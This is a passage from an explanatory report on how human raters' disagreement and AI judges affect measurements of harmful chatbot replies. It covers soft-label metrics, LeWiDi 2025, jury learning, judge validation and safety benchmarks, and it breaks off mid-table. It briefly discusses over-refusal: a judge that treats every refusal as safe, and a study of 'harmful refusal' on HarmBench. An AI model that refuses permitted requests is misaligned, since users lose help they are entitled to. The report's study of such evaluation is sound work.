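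Basile and colleagues argue for keeping all the labels. Some things do not fit a single category, and users can see from the disagreement which cases are borderline. A majority vote also makes the opinion of the largest group look like objective fact. In some experiments, models trained on all the labels made better predictions. The arguments also apply beyond matters of taste. When pathologists graded ovarian tumours in one study, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.25. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, perspectivism, requires more raters, does not suit standard training methods, and makes evaluation harder because there is no single answer to check against.

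For yes-or-no questions, Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters, so that a majority can be statistically significant. One weak method discards any item without such a majority. At the usual 5% level, at least 10 of 12 raters must agree, and a 60% majority would need about 100 raters to be significant. With 12 raters, the method would therefore discard most of the items that divide people.

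### Four ways to score one contested item

Suppose 6 of 10 raters call a chatbot reply harmful. The gold label is "harmful". The soft label, the distribution of the raters' answers, is 60% "harmful" and 40% "not harmful". A researcher could score a system's prediction in at least four ways.

Majority accuracy checks whether the system's more likely label matches the gold label. Cross-entropy compares the predicted share *p* of "harmful" labels with the observed share *q*:

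cross-entropy = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)].

Lower values are better, and confident mistakes raise the value sharply. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions. With two labels it is |*q* − *p*| + |(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)|, or 2|*q* − *p*|. Error per rater is the share of individual raters' labels that the system predicts incorrectly.

The table applies these measures to three invented systems. The first two predict the same label for every rater. The third correctly predicts that six people will say "harmful" but picks those six at random.

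| Prediction | Majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Error per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% harmful; "harmful" for everyone | Right | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 45% harmful; "not harmful" for everyone | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 60% harmful; six raters picked at random | Right | 0.67 | 0 | 0.48 on average |

The first system scores better than the second on the majority label and on error per rater, but worse on both measures of the distribution. The third system predicts the distribution perfectly but gets more individual labels wrong than the first.

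Under cross-entropy, a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this item but 0 on an item where everyone agrees, so a dataset with more contested items will have a worse average even if the system is equally good. Cross-entropy can also penalize errors of the same size differently. Predictions of 90% and 30% are both 30 points off here, but the first adds 0.31 to the score of a perfect prediction and the second adds only 0.19, even though only the second gets the majority wrong. Xu and Jurgens cite such asymmetry as a reason to be cautious about cross-entropy.

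Manhattan distance is easier to interpret, but it can reward hedging. A system that answers 50% to everything would have a distance of only 0.20 on this item, better than either of the first two systems. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, suggest checking for this by comparing the average prediction for items every rater labelled "yes" with the average for items every rater labelled "no". A system that always hedges would show no difference.

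Their own results on real data show that the ranking of two systems can depend on the measure. Five people judged whether each tweet contained an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. On 148 test tweets, a neural model given information about each text's structure beat a simpler statistical model on F1 (0.667 against 0.624) and cross-entropy (0.627 against 0.656). But it did worse on Manhattan distance (0.346 against 0.331, counting the gap for only one of the two labels). Such small differences could be due to chance, but a researcher who reported only one measure would not know that the ranking was in doubt.

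### The problem of having only a few labels

A soft label from five people is a rough estimate of what a population thinks, so even a perfect system will appear to make errors. If exactly 60% of the population finds a reply harmful and a system predicts 60%, its average Manhattan distance from the labels would be 0.33 with five raters, 0.24 with ten and 0.08 with a hundred. A published distance is hard to interpret without these figures, which play the same role as the ceiling on a validity coefficient.

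A small panel can also make a wrong prediction score better than the right one. Suppose 10% of people find a comment harmful. With five raters, a system that correctly predicts 10% would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.24, while one that predicts 0% would have 0.20, because all five raters will usually say "not harmful". A developer who uses this measure to choose a system could therefore pick one that ignores small minorities, which is what perspectivists want to prevent.

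Cross-entropy avoids this problem because predicting the true share gets the best score on average, however few raters there are. The same is true of the squared difference between the predicted and observed shares, which also treats overestimates and underestimates equally. With small panels, squared difference is probably the safest choice for ranking systems, and Manhattan distance is more useful for describing how far off the predictions are.

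### The LeWiDi 2025 shared task

The largest recent comparison of such systems is a competition called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. The 2025 edition contains no harm ratings, but it also tests how well systems predict the ways people will disagree.

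Its four datasets cover sarcasm in conversations, irony in social media replies in nine languages, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. The last uses the VariErr labels. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

The organisers evaluated the systems in two ways, one of which was a soft-label task where a system predicted the distribution of labels for each item. They used Manhattan distance for irony and sentence inference, and Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with numerical scales. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. If every rater chose 5, predicting 4 for everyone gives a distance of 1, and predicting 1 for everyone gives a distance of 4. Manhattan distance would be the same for both predictions.

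In the perspectivist task, a system predicted the label that each particular rater gave. For yes-or-no labels, the measure was the average error rate:

AER = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ [(1 / *a*) Σₖ |*t*ᵢₖ − *p*ᵢₖ|],

where *N* is the number of items, *a* is the number of raters for an item, *t*ᵢₖ is the label that rater *k* gave item *i*, and *p*ᵢₖ is the predicted label. With labels of 0 and 1, the expression in brackets is the share of raters the system got wrong. For numerical scales, the average normalised absolute distance also divides each error by the range of the scale, *s*:

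ANAD = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ [(1 / *a*) Σₖ |*t*ᵢₖ − *p*ᵢₖ| / *s*].

Suppose four raters score a reply 5, 4, 2 and 1 for harm on a five-point scale, and a system predicts 4, 4, 3 and 1. The absolute errors add up to 2 and the range is 4, so the normalised distance is 2 / (4 × 4) = 0.125. The paper's formula also multiplies this by 100, but its results omit that step.

The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that always gave the most common distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better. The soft-label distances have different maximums, so they can't be compared across datasets.

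| Dataset | Items | Raters | Soft label: baseline | Soft label: best | Per rater: baseline | Per rater: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (1 to 6) | 7,036 | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony (yes or no) | 18,778 | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Same meaning (−5 to 5) | 500 | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Sentence inference (three labels) | 500 | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

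The Opt-ICL system came first overall in both tasks. It fine-tunes a large language model for each dataset and includes as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible in the prompt. It then predicts that rater's label for the new item and combines the individual predictions into a distribution. The other two top systems also predicted individual raters' labels first. Including the earlier labels improved Opt-ICL greatly, while demographic information made almost no difference, which agrees with most earlier evidence on predicting individual harm ratings.

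The largest improvements came on the two datasets where the same four people labelled everything. Those raters had also explained their labels in writing. The best systems used these explanations, which most harm datasets lack. The irony data look more like ordinary harm data, with hundreds of raters and about five labels per item. On the irony data, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and it was the only system to beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

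In the irony results, one team's system came closer to the soft labels than the baseline did (0.466 against 0.518) but got more individual labels wrong (41.4% against 31.6%). Another of the best systems on the soft labels was trained directly on Manhattan distance, so its result may partly reflect how that measure treats small minorities.

Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether systems can predict the judgments of new raters, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A safety developer would need that ability to draw any conclusions about users who did not label the data.

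### Missing information or different opinions

A soft label of 60% can arise for different reasons. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous items, which lack information that readers need, from polyphonic ones, which people understand in the same way but judge differently. A comment about "taking out" a "bitch" is ambiguous because it may be a threat or may refer to walking a dog. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because its meaning is clear but people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. More context might settle the first case but not the second. None of the four measures would show whether a system had confused the two.

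Khurana and colleagues propose seven requirements for a system that deals with subjective questions. It should:

- recognise when a question is subjective
- recognise whether an item is ambiguous, polyphonic or both
- identify what in the item causes this
- predict people's judgments accurately
- match how common each opinion is
- represent minority opinions
- present the disagreement without overwhelming the user.

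These can conflict, since listing every minority opinion would make an answer hard to use.

The team also checked 64 papers to see which of these requirements they had evaluated. Most focused on accurate prediction. None directly tested whether a system recognised the type of subjectivity or studied how to present disagreement to users. The search was not exhaustive and usually only one author classified each paper, so the counts are approximate. Still, a good soft-label score evidently covers only part of what a user would need. For example, a moderator who sees "60% harmful" does not know whether to look for the rest of the conversation or to choose between two opinions.

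### Jury learning

The most common practical objection to perspectivism is that a platform still has to decide whether to remove a comment that 60% of raters call harmful. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that models usually have to produce a single output, and that most perspectivist papers still judge that output against an averaged gold label. Personalised models can give each user a different output, but the paper argues that developers then have to decide when personalisation is appropriate. For instance, a system that adapts to its users could support misinformation they already believe.

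In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) offer a way to turn many opinions into one decision. They argue that the person deciding needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people disagree. Their system lets a developer choose a jury, such as six men and six women, and then predicts how its members would vote.

The team trained the system on Kumar's toxicity ratings. For a new comment, it predicts how every rater in the dataset would rate it, using information about the comment, the rater and the rater's demographic groups, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like. It then draws many juries that fit the developer's description and takes the result of the median jury. It also reports how many of the juries would decide differently, and can find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

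In the main experiment, 18 moderators of online communities each composed a jury. The share of non-White people in their juries was 2.9 times that in the original rater pool, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's classifications, which shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the moderators' communities would prefer the new decisions.

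The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were still off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone. Using the median jury protects against errors about a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well if the model is wrong about most jurors in the same way.

Taking the median of many juries also removes much of the randomness in a real jury's verdict. Suppose 60% of the eligible people consider a comment toxic. A single jury of 12 would have a majority for "toxic" about 67% of the time, a tie 18% of the time and a majority for "not toxic" 16% of the time. The median of many such juries would be "toxic" every time. The method therefore works in practice like a majority vote in which the developer has chosen each group's weight. A researcher who already has labels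 from real members of each group can apply the same weights to those labels, without predicting anyone's vote.

### Rules for a forced decision

The choice of rule can determine the outcome. Suppose ten people rate a joke about a group. Four belong to the group, and one of them calls the joke harmful. Five of the other six also call it harmful. The table shows the result under each of four rules.

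| Rule | Result | Decision | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 6 of 10 say "harmful" | Harmful | Everyone counts equally, however much the joke affects them |
| Weighted panel, with 8 of 12 seats for the group | ⅔ × 25% + ⅓ × 83% = 44% | Not harmful | The people most affected should count more, by an amount the developer chooses |
| Priority to the targeted group | 1 of 4 says "harmful" | Not harmful | Only the group's own view should count |
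| Worst-served group | "Harmful" overrules 75% of the group; "not harmful" overrules 83% of outsiders | Harmful | Avoiding a bad result for any one group matters more than satisfying the most people |

The worst-served rule selects the decision that overrules the smallest share of whichever group fares worst. Here it protects the outsiders, even though it sounds as if it would protect the targeted group. With only two groups and a yes-or-no question, it always gives the same answer as a panel that weights the groups equally. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups, because dividing the outsiders by age or religion could change which group is worst served.

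Giving priority to the targeted group's ratings is easiest to defend when the question is whether a remark hurts that group, and harder when a post affects several groups or when its members disagree as much as they did about reclaimed slurs.

Fleisig and colleagues place such rules on a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven". They think everyone in an online community should have a say in its norms, while medical labels should come from people with medical training. They also count lived experience as expertise, which would support giving extra seats to the targeted group. They do not recommend one rule for all cases. Their main advice is to choose a rule openly, instead of using a majority vote by default, so that people can challenge the choice.

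All four rules in the example also assume that the two mistakes are equally serious. If leaving up a harmful comment is three times as bad as removing a harmless one, a platform that counts everyone equally should remove a comment once more than 25% of people find it harmful. A gold label can't be used for this calculation because it doesn't record the size of the minority. One reply to the objection that a distribution is not a decision is that it gives the person who has to decide the information they need.

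Treating the labels as votes may still be wrong. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which people either described an item or judged whether it broke a rule, such as whether an outfit matched a description or violated a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that the rule had been broken than that the relevant features were present. Someone who calls a comment harmful may likewise not want the platform to remove it. If the labels will determine removals, researchers should tell the raters so or ask them about removal directly.

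### Error, prejudice and stereotypes

Another objection is that keeping every opinion may preserve mistakes and prejudice, such as some raters' tendency to label African American English as toxic. Fleisig and colleagues reply that an unusual label is not necessarily prejudiced. A rater can be biased in the statistical sense of being far from the average and still know more about the subject than the other raters. The average may then be the prejudiced answer.

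That reply does not help when the prejudice is real. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend deciding before labelling starts which disagreements are acceptable. People could reasonably label a picture of a painted bird "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". Such limits are much harder to set for hate speech. One possible limit is a rule that dialect alone never makes a comment toxic, which would add a little prescriptive labelling to an otherwise descriptive task.

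It also helps to separate predicting a judgment from acting on it. A company may want to know that many of its users would call a dialect toxic, and an accurate system should predict that, but the company does not have to remove comments on that basis. It can keep the prejudiced labels in the dataset as evidence about the raters and state a rule that excludes them from the criterion for removal.

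A model that predicts raters' opinions may also fall back on a stereotype when it has few labels from a group. A jury with four seats for Black women would then hold four guesses, and the developer might believe it had consulted Black women. Xu and Jurgens warn that models meant to amplify minority opinions can misrepresent them through such stereotypes. They also warn that most fairness evaluations report gaps between groups without a standard for what counts as fair.

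Gordon and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by modelling individual raters instead of groups, and by showing how each juror compares with the rest of their group. The system also does not fill seats from a group with too few raters in the data. These precautions make it harder to treat a group as if all its members thought alike, but they do not show that the predictions are right. Testing the predictions requires labels from group members who were not in the training data.

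Asking real people also has drawbacks. Fleisig and colleagues point out that repeated requests for labels can burden minority groups who get little in return, and that detailed profiles threaten raters' privacy. A reasonable compromise is to use predicted juries to find the items on which groups probably disagree, and then pay members of those groups to label them. The predictions would only select the items, and the standard for scoring would still be people's own answers.

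## Replacing human raters with an AI judge

Many developers already use an AI judge, a language model that labels another system's output according to written instructions. Suppose a benchmark produces 10,000 short chatbot replies for each new version of a system. At the crowd rate of $130 per 1,000 posts, five human labels per reply would cost $6,500 for each version. According to Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, organisations adopt AI judges because they are cheaper, easier to scale and more repeatable than people. Organisations use these judges to score benchmarks, moderate content and check whether automated attacks on a chatbot have succeeded.

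A developer who uses an AI judge still has to show that its labels can be trusted. Developers usually collect several human labels for each item, reduce them to a single gold label and count how often the judge matches it. Human labels are therefore still the criterion, and someone still has to choose the raters. But that choice is now part of validating the judge, where people who read the benchmark results are less likely to notice it.

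### Raters who find two answers reasonable

Most rating forms allow only one answer, a format researchers call forced choice. But a rater may find two answers reasonable, because the comment lacks context or because the instructions define toxicity loosely. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They propose using a response set instead, in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. On a yes-or-no question about toxicity, the rater can mark "toxic", "not toxic" or both.

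Their model treats forced answers as the result of three things:

forced-choice shares = **F** × **E** × θ*.

Here θ* is the distribution of response sets that people would give if they rated carefully. The error-rate table **E** gives the chance that someone with one response set marks another by mistake. **F** gives the chance that someone with a given response set picks each answer when forced to choose only one.

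Suppose 100 people read a comment. Forty find only "toxic" reasonable, 30 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30 find both reasonable. One in ten of those who find only one label reasonable marks the other by mistake.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable views | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Response sets after errors | 39 | 31 | 30 |

Under forced choice, the 30 people in the last column have to pick one label. If half of them pick "toxic", it gets 39 + 15 = 54 votes. If only one in five does, it gets 39 + 6 = 45, and the gold label changes even though nobody's view of the comment has changed.

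A researcher can't work out from the votes how many raters found each answer reasonable either. A split of 54 to 46 would also arise if 54 people found only "toxic" reasonable and 46 found only "not toxic" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations of views fit the same forced answers unless the form has an option for every set of answers a rater could find reasonable. A yes-or-no form would need a third option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

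With response sets, the researcher would learn that 69 people included "toxic" and 61 included "not toxic". A platform could then set its own rule, such as removing a comment if at least half of the raters consider "toxic" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this lets whoever will use the judge decide how to treat doubtful cases, instead of having the outcome depend on the raters' habits.

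Response sets also lose information. Someone who leans strongly towards "toxic" but can imagine a harmless reading will mark both, and so will someone who leans the other way. A very cautious rater might mark both on nearly every comment. Asking for a single preferred answer as well would show which way each rater leans, but it would make the form longer.

The model also assumes that people with the same response set for a comment make the same errors and resolve their doubts in the same way. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. In harm ratings, people who have experienced harassment might choose "toxic" more often than others when in doubt. **F** would then depend on the rater pool, and an estimate from one pool could be wrong for another.

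### How forced choice can select the wrong judge

Doubt matters for validation because an AI judge and the human raters may choose differently when they are unsure. Suppose that one in five of the people unsure about the comment above picks "toxic" when forced to choose. The table compares the human raters with two hypothetical judges, each of which has rated the comment many times.

| | "Toxic" when forced | "Toxic" in response set | "Not toxic" in response set |
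|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 69% | 61% |
| Judge A | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Judge B | 60% | 69% | 61% |

Judge A never marks both answers. Judge B produces the same response sets as people, but when forced to pick one answer, it picks "toxic" in 70% of doubtful cases. On these forced answers, Judge A looks perfect and Judge B gets the majority label wrong. But under the platform's rule, the human ratings and Judge B's would both lead to removal, while Judge A's would leave the comment up.

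Guerdan and colleagues looked for this problem in 11 rating tasks. One covered toxicity in Civil Comments, the source of the Jigsaw data, and others covered qualities such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency. They asked each commercial model for ten ratings of every item, under both forced choice and response sets. They then compared the judge that agreed most with forced-choice human ratings to the judge whose labels worked best for filtering content or estimating how common a property is.

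The existing datasets, including Civil Comments, contained only forced human answers, so the team had to assume what people's response sets would have been. It expressed this assumption as a single number, β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have considered the positive one reasonable. In the first version of the example, 46 people chose "not toxic" and 15 of them found both answers reasonable, so β is 15 / 46, or about 0.33. The team tried a range of β values for people, based on what it had measured in the judges. The results therefore show which judge would be best at each assumed value of β.

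An August 2025 version of the paper tests eight models. On Civil Comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small seventh. Against the reconstructed response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the final version, for NeurIPS 2025, Guerdan and colleagues test nine models and report that judges selected by the usual method perform up to 31% worse than those selected by their own method. The paper's code repository gives an example in which o3-Mini is the best judge but ranks fourth under forced choice. The winner evidently depends on which models are compared, and developers have since released newer ones, so anyone choosing a judge today would have to repeat the test.

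The damage also varied by task. On one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge that ranked highest on the usual agreement measure also performed best in use. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on a measure based on forced answers, but using it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On that task, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. These values come from the models' own ratings, so they are stronger evidence that judges resolve doubt differently from one another than of how judges differ from people.

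A researcher with an existing dataset does not have to relabel all of it. In the August version, Guerdan and colleagues needed only about 100 ratings that paired a forced answer with a response set to select judges almost as well as with complete information. They give conflicting advice for datasets with no response sets. In the August version, they recommend KL divergence, which ranks judges in the same order as the cross-entropy described earlier, and call a related measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, unreliable. In the repository, however, they recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence. A researcher who collects the 100 pairs does not have to choose between the two measures.

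### From the score to the judge to people

Once a judge has passed validation, a developer may use its labels to validate something else, such as an inexpensive classifier that runs on every message. Suppose the classifier's scores correlate at 0.9 with the judge's ratings, and the judge's ratings correlate at 0.6 with people's. The classifier's correlation with people's ratings could then be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89, so its high correlation with the judge does not show that it agrees reasonably well with people.

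To see why, put all three sets of ratings on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's score is then 0.9 times the judge's rating plus a remainder, and people's average rating is 0.6 times the judge's rating plus another remainder. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 and √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.80. The correlation between classifier and people is

*r* = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.80 × *c* ≈ 0.54 + 0.35*c*,

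where *c* is the correlation between the two remainders. Nothing in the first two correlations determines *c*, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

If the remainders are unrelated, *r* is 0.54. It will be higher if the classifier detects something that people notice and the judge misses, such as an insult in local slang. If the classifier exaggerates the judge's faults, *r* will be lower. For example, the judge might give too much weight to swear words and the classifier even more. Where their scores differ, the classifier's would then tend to be further from people's ratings.

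The next table keeps the classifier's correlation with the judge at 0.9 and varies the judge's correlation with people.

| Judge with people | Classifier with people: lowest | If remainders are unrelated | Classifier with people: highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Even if a judge correlates at 0.9 with people, the classifier's own correlation with people could fall anywhere in a wide range. Correcting for noisy human labels still leaves the range wide. If the 0.6 came from averages of five raters as consistent as Kumar's, the corrected figure would be about 0.74, and the classifier's correlation with average opinion could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.96.

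The developer rarely needs to rely on the chain, because the classifier can score the same human-labeled items that the developer used to validate the judge. The developer can then measure the classifier's correlation with people directly, with an ordinary margin of error.

### Why more items don't make up for a single judge

Different judges also give different results. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used about 350,000 judgments to measure how much the choice of judge affects comparisons between AI systems. Nine judges scored replies from as many as 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale from 0 to 5, and repeated each rating three times. The prompts came from three general chat benchmarks and a set that Anand selected for how well it distinguishes systems. These prompts did not test for harm, so the exact figures may not carry over to safety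 ratings.

The analysis uses generalizability theory, with the systems as the thing being measured. The important source of error is disagreement between judges about particular systems. Suppose a judge treats every refusal as safe, even when the refusal repeats a slur from the question. It will favour a chatbot that refuses often, on every prompt where this happens. Adding prompts measures that favouritism more precisely but does nothing to reduce it. With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, reliability approaches

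σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ),

where σ²ₛ is the variance between systems that the judges agree on, and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from judges favouring different systems. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula. With *n* judges, σ²ₛⱼ is divided by *n*.

| Prompts | Highest reliability with one judge | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 |
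| Anand's selected set | 0.75 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 |

On AlpacaEval 2, one judge would need 153 prompts to match the reliability of two judges with 30 prompts. Adding judges can't entirely make up for having too few prompts. MT-Bench needs 25 judges partly because 30 prompts are too few. With unlimited prompts, the formula gives only three judges.

These figures also depend on which judges one includes. The nine included an older model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the highest reliability for a single judge on MT-Bench rises from 0.60 to just under 0.80, and it exceeds 0.80 on the other three sets of prompts. Extra prompts cannot remove disagreement between judges in either case, but a developer who chooses capable judges will have less of it.

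Changing the rating task can help more than adding judges. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, which have a ten-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed on matched material fell from 18 to 3. Asking which of two replies was better worked even better, with reliability for a single judge reaching 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so a developer would have to run every comparison in both orders. In safety work, a comparison also doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable, because the less dangerous of two dangerous answers still wins.

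A panel of AI judges may be less varied than its size suggests. In a separate test with five open-weight models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after accounting for differences in how they used the scale. Averaging scores, even across a varied panel, will not remove an error that all the judges share.

### What one judge's consistency can tell a developer

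Asking one judge the same question several times is much cheaper than assembling a panel, and it measures random variation in the model's answers. Anand found that AI judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were, and far more consistent than crowd workers. The comparison needs care because 99.8% of Anand's repeated requests initially returned a stored copy of the first answer, which would have made every judge appear perfectly consistent if Anand had not noticed.

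An AI judge can make the same mistake consistently, and Zhu explains why reliability statistics from one judge with one prompt cannot reveal such mistakes. If the judge rates every sarcastic reply too leniently, the leniency looks like a real difference between sarcastic replies and others. Telling the two apart requires labels from another source. Varying the judge or the wording of its prompt at least shows whether the ratings depend on either.

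An AI judge's scores can correlate highly with correct labels even when most of its errors go in one direction. In Zhu's test on science answers, the model's total marks correlated at 0.92 with the correct ones. But it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and denied credit for only 0.1% of the points that were present, which raised the average mark by almost 0.5 out of 10. A safety judge with the same tendency could rank replies well and still approve too many of them.

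Reporting the two error rates separately would expose this and help with repairs. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know where to start rewriting. By contrast, the dependability index, a statistic some might mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions, ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 when the judge's actual accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.96. Even for the correct marks, which contain no errors, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68.

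When raters disagree about what is harmful, a developer can report an AI judge's error rates only relative to a named group of raters. The same judge may be too lenient by one group's standards and too strict by another's.

### Whose labels a judge reproduces

A single figure for agreement with "human raters" hides these differences. A developer can instead measure the judge's agreement with each group of raters that matters for the product. DICES-350 would allow this, though the developer would have to rule out differences in thresholds and noise, as in the regional comparison of Perspective.

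If the judge matches one group poorly, an easy remedy is to put an identity in the prompt, for example by asking for the rating that a Black woman in her twenties would give. This idea has limited support, because demographic details usually added little to predictions of individual raters' labels. Such a prompt could still move the judge's average rating toward the group's, though the small models that Saakyan and colleagues tested had mixed success with cultural zones.

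Identity prompts may also exaggerate a real difference. In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", 71% of Black raters and 44% of White raters called the reply unsafe. If an AI judge always answered "unsafe" when prompted as a Black rater and "safe" when prompted as a White one, it would match the majority in each group but widen the gap from 27 percentage points to 100. A panel simulated this way would not represent the 29% of Black raters who did not call the reply unsafe.

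A fair test would compare a group's real labels with the judge's ratings when the prompt gives it the group's own identity, no identity or a randomly chosen one. If the group's own identity doesn't bring the ratings closer to the real labels than a random one does, the description adds nothing useful. If it does, the developer should still check that the spread of the judge's answers resembles the spread among real members. Examples of the group's past labels may work better than a description, as they did for individual raters, but someone has to collect them from real people first.

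### Uses that keep people in the process

AI judges are most defensible where people check the results that matter, as in screening. A red team with 100,000 chatbot replies can have a judge pick out the few thousand most likely to be harmful and have people label those. A false alarm takes little of the raters' time, so the team can set a low threshold for flagging replies. The team uses the judge to help find examples of failure and doesn't have to treat its labels as the criterion.

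An AI judge can also label clear cases, such as a reply that gives a bread recipe or one that openly threatens the user. The groups described in earlier sections would mostly agree on these, so the choice of raters matters less. But people may disagree about a case that AI judges label consistently. Every judge could label a reclaimed slur "toxic" under every prompt, even though members of the targeted group disagree about it.

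A developer could send human raters the uncertain cases, such as replies where the judge marks both answers in its response set, where several judges disagree, or where the label changes with the wording of the instructions. The developer could also send them replies that involve a targeted group, however certain the judge's label appears, because raters' identities matter most for those replies.

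People should also label a random sample of the cases the judge treats as clear. Suppose a judge sorts 10,000 replies as follows, and a panel from the intended population supplies the human labels.

| Judge's result | Replies | Labelled by people | Unsafe according to people | Estimated unsafe total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 8,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 160 |
| Uncertain | 1,500 | 1,500 | 600 (40%) | 600 |
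| Clearly unsafe | 500 | 100 | 95 (95%) | 475 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,900 | | 1,235 |

The estimated unsafe rate is 12.4%, with a margin of about 1.3 percentage points, and people have labelled less than a fifth of the replies. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the "clearly safe" group, where a small error rate applies to many replies. Without the audit, the developer would have missed about 160 unsafe replies. Even if people had found none among the 300, the true rate in that group could still be about 1%, or up to 80 missed cases.

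The estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor, because its validity depends on the human labels and the random sampling. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise or sends more replies to human raters than necessary.

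## Reporting the result and testing whether rankings survive a change of raters

Developers who measure how often several chatbots give unsafe replies usually publish a ranking. Most readers see the ranking but not the labels behind it. To judge the ranking, they need enough information to work out whether other raters would have ranked the chatbots differently.

### What safety benchmarks report now

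Few benchmarks provide this information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 79 (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. According to the review, the "truth value" that scores are supposed to approximate is typically the output of an automated labeller or an AI judge. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a share of passes and failures. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Nearly all the benchmarks mention uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

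Their checklist for designers includes stating whose values inform the judgments of harm and reporting agreement between raters, human or AI. Their own demonstration benchmark, on replies to teenagers about mental health, provides only limited evidence of such agreement. An AI judge labelled every reply and matched expert judgments exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The comparison also didn't test whether teenagers would agree with the experts.

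Research papers that use human raters have similar gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Those papers often reported how they recruited raters and how much the raters labelled. They often left out the raters' training and demographics, how disagreements were settled and the agreement figures, especially when the ratings were used to evaluate a model.

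### What agreement with the labels leaves unproven

Even if everyone accepted a benchmark's labels, its total score could still mislead. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five sets of tests into one number. Four of the five seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found that almost every model passes almost every item in three of the four, so they examined the fourth, HarmBench. They had results for 81 models on 398 items, with each reply scored by two AI judges, and they counted a pass only when both judges gave full marks.

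Their method, item response theory, predicts whether a model will pass an item. If a single tendency to refuse explains the results, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

*P*ᵢⱼ = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the item separates models, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The team set aside a fifth of the results, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and tested their predictions on the results set aside. The measure was log-loss, another name for the cross-entropy used earlier to score soft labels, so lower is better.

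| Assumption | Log-loss |
|---|---|
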